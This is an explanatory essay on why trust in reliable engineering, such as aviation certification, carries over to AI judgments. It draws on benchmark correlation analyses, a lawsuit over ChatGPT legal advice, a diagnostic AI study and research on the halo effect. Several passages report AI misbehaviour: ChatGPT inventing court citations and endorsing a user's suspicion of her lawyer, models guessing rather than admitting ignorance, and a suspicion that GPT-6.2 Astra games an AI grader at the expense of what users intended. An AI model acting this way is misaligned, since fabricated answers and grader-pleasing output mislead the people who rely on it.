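# Borrowed Credibility: How Trust in Reliable Technology Carries Over to AI Judgments

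## What does it mean for AI to borrow credibility from engineering?

Borrowed credibility is trust in a system's output that rests on the record of a different technology, system or task. For example, a woman trusts her calculator, her satnav and the airliners she flies on. When a former employer offers her money to drop a claim for unpaid wages, she asks a chatbot whether to accept, and it gives her a fluent answer advising her to hold out for more. She may follow this advice partly because machines have served her well so far. To that extent, she is crediting the chatbot with a record that calculators, satnavs and aircraft built up. The advice could still be right, but that record gives her very little reason to think so.

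A lawsuit in federal court in Chicago comes close to this case. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), which is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleges that a woman settled a disability claim in January 2024 and wanted to reopen it a year later. Her lawyer replied that she had signed a release and that the case was permanently closed. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion, drafted by ChatGPT, to reopen the case. The judge denied it because a change of mind is not a reason to reopen a lawsuit. Dozens more filings followed, including one that, according to the insurer, cites a court decision that does not exist.

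That is one side's account. OpenAI asked the judge in May to end the suit, arguing that the insurer should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT instead of the company, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The case was still pending in October, when Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026) cited two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18 percent of filings by people who represent themselves.

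The complaint doesn't establish why the woman believed ChatGPT over her lawyer, but she told a court that she saw it as "a tool specifically designed to help individuals like [her]". This is a belief about what the program is for, which is often where trust starts. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See that later researchers still build on, sorts the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (what it has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its makers built it). It describes an experiment in which operators read a description of what some automation was for and trusted its purpose highly from the start.

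### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is how often a system performs as required for a stated use under stated conditions. A reliability figure is meaningless unless both are specified. For example, a satnav that finds the right street on mapped roads may be useless in a tunnel or on a building site.

Trust, by contrast, is an attitude, which Lee and See define as a person's belief that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour. The woman relies on the chatbot when she turns the offer down, whether or not she says she trusts AI. Trust and reliance often differ. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) points out that people sometimes follow advice they doubt because a deadline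 is close or because everyone around them is following it. Lee and See also cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. A survey of trust is therefore weak evidence about what people will do.

It is also hard for users to see how reliable a system is. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, which people judge from the cues available to them, such as their own experience, a certificate, or someone else's opinion. One person's assessment then becomes a cue for the next person. Credibility is borrowed when the cue comes from a different machine or a different job.

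Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's actual reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. Overtrust contributed to the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours. Distrust led operators in some paper mills to reject automated controllers that could have helped them.

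A person can trust the same system too little for one task and too much for another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot explains legal terms correctly 98 times in 100 and judges settlement offers well 60 times in 100. Someone who expects it to be right about 85 times in 100 on every question will trust its definitions too little and its settlement advice too much, even if 85 is its correct overall average. Lee and See would describe this person's trust as low in functional specificity, meaning that it reflects the system as a whole rather than its separate functions.

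### How engineering earned its reputation

Passengers who trust an airliner are trusting the result of a long procedure, most of which they never see. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) attributes aviation's safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and analysis, and risk management once aircraft are in service.

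The manufacturer starts with written requirements for the whole aircraft and uses them to derive requirements for each system, then each component. Verification runs in the opposite direction, from the component up to the aircraft. Equipment that matters for safety must work throughout the operating envelope (the range of normal flight conditions in the flight manual) and in the turbulence, lightning and rain that crews can reasonably expect to meet. After the aircraft enters service, the industry keeps collecting data from real flights and looks for events that tend to precede accidents, so that it can act before one happens. The regulator, not the manufacturer, decides whether the design complies.

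The targets are numerical. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, the permitted frequency of a failure falls as its consequences get worse:

| Severity of the failure condition | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: significantly reduced safety margins | on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
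| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ is one failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flying by a single airliner. The limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. Designers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and ensure that no such failure is catastrophic by itself.

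The billion comes from a simple calculation. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and that the industry aimed for fewer than one, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each one's equal share is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion hours. An older European regulatory text, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, sets out the same division.

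The figure is a forecast. Engineers predict how many times the failure will occur over the life of every aircraft of the type, and divide by the hours they expect those aircraft to fly. The FAA treats the result as a guideline that supplements engineering judgment, and generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough. Even in aviation, then, the number is only as reliable as the analysis behind it. It deserves some trust because the applicant has to justify the assumptions and the data to an outside body.

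Aviation rules let a manufacturer cite comparable service experience on other airplanes, but only "if shown to be valid for the proposed installation". The FAA likewise calls a system "conventional" only when its function, technology and intended use all match, or closely resemble, those of approved systems in common use. A chatbot giving legal advice differs from a calculator in all three respects.

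Trust in calculators and satnavs took less work to establish, and users did much of the checking themselves. A wrong turning shows up within minutes, and anyone who doubts a sum can redo it on paper.

### What an AI judgment lacks

The settlement question would not get past the first step of certification, because nobody has written down what a correct answer is. A good settlement depends on the odds of winning in court, the cost of getting there and how badly the client needs the money now, and two competent lawyers can disagree about all three. If the woman accepts the offer, the outcome won't resolve the disagreement, because she never finds out what a judge would have awarded her.

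Some failures do become public. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America cites two earlier court cases as evidence that ChatGPT has a history of inventing legal citations. Such cases show that the failure happens but not how often, because nobody has counted the legal questions ChatGPT answered correctly or the bad answers that never reached a judge.

Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, object that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) works without clearly defined thresholds for certainty and leaves users to verify its output. They argue that its makers market it as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility when it fails. Terms of use can at least limit what people use it for. By the insurer's account, OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal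 advice. But unlike an operating envelope, which marks out conditions under which somebody has shown that the equipment works, a clause in the terms of use comes with no evidence that the AI works for the uses it permits.

The FAA faces a related difficulty within aviation. In conventional engineering, a designer can explain why each low-level requirement exists and trace it to the requirement above. In a neural network, the low-level detail consists of thousands or more numerical weights that were set by training, and nobody can trace them to a stated requirement. Listing the ways the system might fail is also harder, since some of its anomalous behaviour may be impossible to identify. The FAA therefore wants to gain experience with low-risk uses first, and wants new safety assurance for each new version of a trained system. In its roadmap, the agency deliberately avoids speaking of trust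 in AI and keeps responsibility with the designer. If an AI component cannot inherit an aircraft's credibility by being installed in it, a chatbot with no connection to aircraft has an even weaker claim to that credibility.

None of this makes AI unreliable by nature. The FAA notes that the newest standard for airborne collision avoidance, ACAS X, uses risk models that engineers developed through machine learning. ACAS X has a job narrow enough to specify and test. Chatbots also do work that people can check. For example, anyone can compare an answer about a filing deadline with the court's rules. The gap is widest for judgments, where people most want advice and have the least to check it against.

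### Three sources of borrowed credit

A chatbot can borrow credibility from unrelated machines, from other systems that people call AI, or from the same model's success on other tasks. All three sources may influence the same user, but they require different evidence.

When the woman thinks of her calculator, she gives the AI credit that unrelated machines have earned. Psychologists have proposed mechanisms for this, including the halo effect (letting one good quality colour the rating of others) and the machine heuristic (the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate and objective than people). Lee and See add that people often judge by category. For example, they trust an engineer they have never met because engineers must meet educational and regulatory standards. This shortcut misleads people when they put something in the wrong category, and the category "computer" includes both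 the calculator and the chatbot. There is little direct evidence that trust carries over in this way. Lee and See report a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. That is consistent with a general trust in machines, though pilots differ from students in many other ways.

One AI system can gain credibility from another because both are called AI. A collision-avoidance system and a chatbot may both rely on machine learning, and a news report may call both of them AI, but they have different tasks and separate test results. The FAA doubts that any single type of evidence could suit every AI application, because the methods and uses vary so much. On that view, a good safety record for one AI system is mostly evidence about that system.

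The same model's success on other tasks is the most tempting source of borrowed credibility, because the record belongs to the system giving the advice. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America notes that ChatGPT passed the Uniform Bar Examination, the test that many US states set for new lawyers, with a score of 297, then turns two paragraphs later to the invented citations. The same product can do both. An exam supplies the facts and has a marking scheme, whereas a client's question may leave out the one fact that decides it, such as a release she signed a year ago. The score is evidence of legal knowledge, but it doesn't show how well the model can advise on a particular settlement.

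Distrust can also carry over from one system to another. Schlicker and colleagues point to research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system fail go on to underestimate it. When people trust a system because of its category, one failure can lower their trust in the whole category. Lee and See describe this kind of trust as fragile and liable to collapse when something abnormal happens, because it was never based on how the particular person or machine performed. Someone who has read about court decisions invented by AI may then ignore a chatbot's correct warning that her deadline to file a claim is near, or refuse a well-tested document-search tool because it is also called AI.

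## When does success in one domain justify trust in another?

A model's record in one domain is evidence about its reliability in another if models that do well in the first also tend to do well in the second. A domain here is a class of questions or tasks on which someone can measure a model's reliability separately. ChatGPT's bar exam score would support trusting its settlement advice if models with higher exam scores generally gave better settlement advice. How much the score supports that trust depends on how strong the tendency is and how hard settlement advice is for models in general.

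### Predicting one score from another

Suppose that many models have taken two tests, A and B. Linear regression, a standard statistical method, estimates a model's score on B from its score on A:

expected score on B = average on B + correlation × (spread of B ÷ spread of A) × (score on A − average on A)

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average. The correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores move together. At 0, the score on A gives no information about B, and at 1, a model's lead on A determines its lead on B. The correlation is negative if models that do well on A tend to do badly on B.

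In an invented example, models average 80 on A and 50 on B, with a spread of 10 on each. One model scores 95 on A, 15 points above average. If the correlation between scores on A and B is 0.8, its expected score on B is 50 + 0.8 × (10 ÷ 10) × 15 = 62. If the correlation is 0.2, the expected score is 53. Someone who assumes the model will also score 95 on B overestimates its expected score by 33 points at the higher correlation and by 42 at the lower one.

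Most of that error arises because B is a harder test. The average score on B is 30 points lower, so even a perfect correlation would give an expected score of only 65. Anyone deciding how far to trust a model on B should therefore start with how well models in general do on B, and then consider how good this one is.

The estimate is typically off by the spread of B multiplied by √(1 − correlation²). If the spread is 10 points, the typical error is 6 points at a correlation of 0.8 and 9.8 points at 0.2. The latter is only slightly better than guessing the average for every model, which would typically be off by 10 points.

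The same mistake leads users to distrust a model when B is the easier test. Suppose a model scores 55 on a hard test where the average is 50, and B has an average of 80. If the two sets of scores have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.8, the model's expected score on B is 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 84. A user who expects 55 again underestimates the model by 29 points.

All this assumes the score on A is sound. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why the company stopped reporting results on a well-known programming test. Models that had seen the problems during training were more likely to solve them, so rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test. If 5 points of the 15-point lead in the example came from such exposure, the expected score on B would be 58 instead of 62.

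### The evidence for a general ability

The best argument for carrying trust across domains is that models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard on which one independent firm runs every model through the same tests. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard had complete results on 12 tests for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation in scores.

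Four of the tests imitated paid professional work or multi-step computer tasks. They correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. So an exam score probably carries some information about professional work, at least the kinds that people have turned into tests.

Other analyses have found similar results. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between tests. The median is 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories, such as maths and coding, so the correlation falls surprisingly little when the subject changes. In the invented example, a correlation of 0.68 would give an expected score of about 60, though a rank correlation only approximates the correlation the formula needs. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds an even stronger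 pattern among 19 models on five tests. One component explains 90 percent of the variation in their scores, whereas the general factor in human intelligence tests typically explains 40 to 60 percent.

Researchers disagree about how many abilities explain these numbers. Earlier studies found one, two or three. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models studied and to test sets too narrow to represent the full range of tasks.

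They also disagree about why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" explanation with a "contingent" one. On the deep explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it helps with all of them. On the contingent explanation, each ability takes separate work, and the scores rise together because customers want models that do many things and developers work on all of them.

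The data fit both explanations, but one pattern slightly favours the contingent one. After removing the general component, Epoch AI found a smaller one that distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at multi-step computer tasks and weak at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and excellence in maths had not followed automatically. Later improvement in maths wouldn't settle the matter, because Anthropic may have worked on maths directly.

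The difference matters for the woman with the settlement offer. If the deep explanation is right, a model's success on tests is evidence about how it will do on untested tasks. If the contingent one is right, success extends mainly to the tasks that developers worked on, and without a test they have little to guide their work on a task. Correlations between existing tests can't show which explanation is right, because they don't directly measure performance on tasks outside those tests.

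### What a correlation leaves out

Scores on two tests can be perfectly correlated across models even when every model does much worse on one of the tests. Suppose three models score 60%, 80% and 95% on legal definitions, and 10%, 30% and 45% on settlement advice. The correlation is 1, because each model scores 50 points lower on the advice, but even the best model gets more than half of the advice wrong. A buyer could use the definitions test to pick the best adviser of the three, but would be unwise to follow its advice.

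The published correlations also cover a wider range of models than most people choose between. Epoch AI warns that some of its data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. The correlations are less useful for choosing between two current models, because the models are close in ability and a small difference in one subject can easily reverse in another.

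Part of the general factor may reflect progress over time. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend cut that factor's share of the variation common to the tests from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, which still leaves a large general component. Zhu also cites Kearns's analysis of an older leaderboard, in which controlling for model size reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. With a correlation of 0.48, the expected score in the invented example would be 57.

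A model's particular strengths add some information beyond its overall rank. Zhu hid the results of one work-like test at a time and predicted them from the other 11 tests. With the best-fitting statistical methods, a profile of several factors predicted the hidden results modestly better than a single general factor did. With another family of methods, the single factor predicted better, so the gain is uncertain.

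General scores can also lead people to distrust a good specialised model. Epoch AI cautions that its general capability index may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own domain. A hospital that ranked software by such an index could reject a program for being unable to write code, even though it reads heart scans well.

### How uneven models are in late 2026

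A model has jagged capabilities when the tasks it does well and badly do not match human ideas of difficulty. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 standard tests and confirmed that one general factor underlies them. They also found that models failed at tasks that people find easy.

In one of these tasks, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes that can't contain one. The researchers gave each model a full record of its earlier moves. With the same help, 11 human participants averaged 0.98 out of 1. Several models scored close to zero on the harder version with images. GPT-5 scored 0.631 in one image condition and 0.989 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. These models are about a year old and newer ones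 may do better, but the results show that a model with a strong general score can still have an odd, specific weakness.

Mathematics is now AI's most spectacular strength. *AI versus mathematics?* (Plus Maths, 2026) dates the change to mid-May 2026, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in the subject. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) counts about three famous open problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which had stood for 80 years. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted an AI-assisted solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down into infinities. They concluded that the equations can, even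 without any outside force driving the fluid.

Also in November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. No human has read all 17 million lines of the formal proof, but mathematicians can accept it because it is written in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. Lean requires every term in the theorem to be exactly defined, checks each step of the proof, and rejects the proof if any step is wrong, however brilliant the rest is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend by the Riemann hypothesis, but they don't have to trust Claude.

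These results show what AI can do at its best, but they don't give a success rate. Pagel describes systems that run many attempts in parallel, with some agents supervising others and abandoning dead ends. Readers see the proof that worked but not how many attempts failed, and a user who asks a chatbot one question gets one attempt.

The results for factual questions are very different. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the firm whose leaderboard Zhu used, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for factual accuracy. But at its maximum effort setting, Astra has a "hallucination rate" of 59 percent. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, calculated as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer.

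A rate of 59 percent doesn't mean that 59 percent of the answers are wrong. The table compares a model that has this guess rate with an imaginary, more cautious one that has a rate of 4 percent. The accuracy scores are invented too, and each model faces 1,000 questions:

| | Model with a 59% guess rate | Model with a 4% guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 236 | 24 |
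| Questions declined | 164 | 576 |
| Share of its answers that are right | 72% | 94% |

The model with the higher guess rate answers more questions correctly, but its answers deserve less trust. Someone who can check each answer might prefer it, but otherwise the model that declines more often is the better choice, and its many refusals are no reason to trust its answers less.

An update can make a model more reliable in one domain and less reliable in another. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's overall index but no higher on its index of coding agents. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, gained 2 points overall and lost 3 on coding. Most of that loss came from one test in which it left out key facts more often than its predecessor. These results are a good reason to want fresh evidence for each version, as the FAA does for trained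 systems in aircraft.

Reliability can also vary between tasks within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) complete research work without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between 1 August and 18 October the agents succeeded in an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Their success at monitoring would therefore have been a poor reason for a researcher to trust them with the serving code.

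OpenAI also grouped tasks by how long they would take a person. From March to October, the share that agents completed rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Better delegation could explain part of the rise, because researchers may have changed what they gave to agents as they learned what agents could do. The rates also apply to tasks that OpenAI's staff thought worth delegating, so an outsider with less sense of what agents can do might see lower rates.

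Judgment seems to lag behind problem-solving, although the evidence for this is opinion rather than success rates. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), says that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Both criticisms concern the ability that matters most to someone seeking advice.

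### A case where distrust would be the mistake

In October 2026 Microsoft published strong evidence that people shouldn't dismiss an AI's opinion about an illness just because ChatGPT has invented court decisions. The announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), accompanied a paper in *Science* about the diagnostic system MAI-DxO.

The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and on more typical emergency department cases. The system could ask for more information about the simulated patient, order tests and revise its diagnosis based on the results. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of the complex cases. Physicians reached it in 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and in 22 percent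 without them. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

These scores measure diagnosis directly, so they should count for far more than an AI's record with legal citations. A patient with a puzzling illness who can see only one generalist would have good reason to take MAI-DxO's diagnosis seriously and ask the doctor to test for it.

The study has important limits. It compared the system with individual physicians, but a hospital could refer a difficult case to specialists or discuss it in a team. The cases were simulations with an expected diagnosis, whereas real patients may forget symptoms or describe them badly. The scores also don't measure whether patients would get better treatment or recover more often. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will interact with the system and researchers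 will compare its assessments with physicians'.

The scores also do not apply to whatever chatbot a patient uses. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, explains that MAI-DxO makes one model play five doctors. One ranks the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, a fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the reasoning for consistency.

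One of the paper's examples shows why this might matter. A patient had suffered for months from falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 by itself pursued nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation that missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's earlier stomach surgery and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and confirmed scurvy. One example isn't enough to show how much the five roles help in general. But a patient who trusted an ordinary chatbot with the same symptoms because of MAI-DxO's success would be relying on the record of a system that works differently.

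### Why checkable answers are more reliable

In mathematics and diagnosis, unlike in settlement advice, someone can compare the output with a right answer. One benefit is that they can discard mistakes. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. If the model makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 percent. Without the program, a user who picks an attempt at random has only a 10 percent chance of a correct solution. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model may fail every time on a problem that is currently too hard for it, but the example shows how an unreliable model can form part of a reliable system.

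If a program can check answers, developers can also use it in training to reward the right ones millions of times without human effort. Otherwise, they must rely on ratings from people or other models, and training can then favour answers that the rater likes over answers that are right. Mowshowitz suspects something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader will value even when the user intended something else.

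Errors also come to light sooner. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The Rundown AI reported that by the next day the company had withdrawn three manuscripts, because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and had revised fourteen others. A system's success on famous problems is therefore not enough reason to trust its other results. Pagel notes that just under half of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in 2026 came with Lean proofs. Trust in any of the others should depend on whether somebody has checked it.

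Checking only helps people who can do it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build a mathematical model of a worker who gives a task to an AI, looks for errors and redoes the task after finding one. If the worker delegates every task, the formula is:

chance of success = AI's success rate + (1 − AI's success rate) × share of errors caught × worker's success rate

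In the main illustration, the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker, alone, 75 percent. A worker who delegates everything and checks nothing therefore drops to 65 percent. Catching half of the AI's errors raises the figure to 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 78 percent, and catching them all raises it to about 91 percent. With these numbers, delegation beats working alone only if the worker catches more than about 38 percent of the AI's errors.

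Checking takes effort, however, so a worker who is bad at it may rationally do less of it. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI can raise the quality of work from people who verify well while lowering it for others, even when nobody is biased about what the AI can do. This theoretical result depends on the model's assumptions, including that checking never leads a worker to reject a correct answer. In practice it sometimes will. With the same success rates, a worker who distrusted the AI and redid its correct answers would get a quarter of them wrong.

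A lawyer with access to a legal database can look up every case a chatbot cites, and so can use a chatbot that sometimes invents cases. A client without that access or legal training may not notice the invented ones. The chatbot is equally reliable for both, but the client has much less reason to rely on it. Similarly, a reader can check a news summary against the original article, but only by doing the reading that the summary was meant to save.

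### Judgments that nobody can score

Checking a chatbot's forecasts takes many cases. If it gives the woman a 70 percent chance of winning her wage claim and she loses, the forecast may still have been a good one. To test it, someone would have to collect many claims to which the chatbot gave a 70 percent chance and see whether about 70 in 100 succeeded. But claims that settle never produce a verdict, and they may differ from those that go to trial, so a chatbot could do well on the trials and badly on claims like hers.

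Even a perfect forecast wouldn't determine what she should do. Suppose she has a 70 percent chance of winning $10,000, and pursuing the claim would cost her $500 whether she wins or loses. Going to court is then worth $6,500 on average. If her former employer offers her $6,000 to settle, she gains $500 on average by refusing, but she has a 30 percent chance of losing $500. Someone with savings might reasonably refuse the offer, and someone whose rent is due might reasonably accept it. To mark only one of these answers correct, a test's designers would have to decide for her how much risk she should bear.

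Developers can ask experienced lawyers to rate such advice, who would catch advice that misstates the law or ignores a signed release. But the ratings would show only whether lawyers agree with the advice, which doesn't establish that it is right, particularly where lawyers disagree among themselves.

The regression formula can't help with the choice itself. Without correct answers, there are no scores on B from which to calculate an average, a spread or a correlation with the bar exam. How much risk to take is up to her, but other parts of her question do have answers. She can ask a lawyer or a free legal clinic whether the chatbot has described the law correctly. Its estimate of her chances deserves as much weight as its record on similar claims can support, if anyone has compiled one.

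## Why do people credit experts and machines beyond what they have shown?

People credited one another with abilities they hadn't shown long before chatbots existed. In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published an analysis of the ratings army officers gave their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook on hiring, gives some of the figures. One judge rated 137 aviation cadets on several qualities, and the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. When eight judges rated the same men, ratings for general ability as an officer correlated at 0.67, on average, with those for flying ability, a far more specialised skill.

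The textbook attributes such correlations to the halo effect, in which a judge's general liking or dislike of a man influences every rating. But the correlations alone can't prove this. The brighter cadets may really have been better leaders, just as AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. To tell the halo effect from a real link between qualities, a researcher has to change the general impression while keeping the particular qualities the same.

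In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed each of 118 students one of two videotaped interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. In one interview he was friendly and respectful towards students. In the other he was cold, and explained that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. The students rated him on eight-point scales, and liking averaged 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version also found his physical appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms followed the same pattern. His accent appealed to about half of the warm group and irritated nearly all of the cold group.

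He might have smiled more in the friendly interview, so the researchers showed the recordings without sound to another 34 students. Their ratings of his looks and mannerisms hardly differed between the two interviews. The first group had apparently judged his looks by what he said.

The students didn't notice that liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings. When the researchers asked some of them whether it had, most said no. Others were asked whether those other ratings had affected how much they liked him, and students who had seen the cold version believed that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. People's explanations of why they trust a source are therefore weak evidence of their actual reasons. Someone who says she trusts a chatbot for its careful reasoning may be wrong about why she trusts it.

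Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form of the halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people use a general impression to fill a gap in their knowledge, for example by assuming that a pleasant politician has good policies. In the strong form, the impression changes their judgment of something they can examine for themselves. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall that comes close to the strong form. Male students rated an essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor.

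The weak form is enough to mislead someone who can't check the advice she gets. If the strong form also applies to chatbots, reading the advice closely may not protect her. However, neither experiment involved a machine, and a warm manner is different from a record of success.

### Experts outside their field

Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and the Nobel Peace Prize, and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Researchers tested his claims and did not find these effects. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses Pauling as an example of an epistemic trespasser, an expert in one field who passes judgment in another without the competence to do so. Pauling's reputation as a double laureate helped promote the treatment, and vitamin manufacturers funded his campaign and made fortunes.

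Ballantyne, a philosopher, defines a field as a set of questions. An expert in that field has enough evidence to answer them reliably and enough skill to interpret the evidence well. An expert who trespasses on another field may lack the evidence, the skill or both. Experts can trespass without realising it because many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a good answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, researchers draw on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to explain the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Whether to accept a settlement is also a hybridized question, because the answer depends on the client's finances as well as the law.

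An expert who faces a hybridized question can learn the other field, or answer only the part that belongs to her own. She can also make a conditional claim, such as "if the economists are right about this, then the law requires that". Otherwise, Ballantyne argues, recognising that she has trespassed gives her a reason to be less confident, unless she has good reason to accept one of three defences:

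- **The other field has nothing relevant to offer.** Ballantyne accepts this defence against astrology. But outsiders often misjudge which fields are worthless.
- **Her own field's evidence settles the question.** If it did, the experts would usually have stopped arguing.
- **Her skills transfer to the other field.** Ballantyne expects this to be among the most common defences. Even when it is true, she still lacks the other field's evidence.

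Skills sometimes transfer from one task to another. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which schoolboys fired a BB gun at an underwater target. Some had first learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. But the new task closely resembled the old one. Ballantyne draws on psychological research to argue that transfer between whole fields faces more obstacles, and that people who fail at it often believe they have succeeded.

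Some critics think Ballantyne is too strict. The economics blog Noahpinion, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to assign each question to a particular group of experts, and objects that he neglects the benefits of outsiders' work. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. But they add that a justified trespasser must also know when and to whom to defer, which involves taking the opinions and debates of the field's experts very seriously. Ballantyne objects to confident opinions about another field, not to investigating its questions.

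These arguments concern how confident the expert should be. The listener is in a worse position, because she may know little about either field and have only the expert's reputation to judge by. The borders between fields are also less clear for a chatbot, whose training text covers nearly all of them. But the claim that its success on the bar exam transfers to settlement advice is a version of Ballantyne's third defence and needs the same kind of evidence.

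### A rule of thumb about machines

In 2019 S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested one version of the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. They had 160 participants make airline reservations with either a machine agent or a human one. Those who dealt with the machine were more willing to give their credit card details. Participants with a strong prior belief in the heuristic disclosed more to the machine than other participants did, but no more to the human, so they were probably not just more open with everyone. The experiment concerned the safety of personal data, though, and people could trust a machine with their data without believing its judgments are correct.

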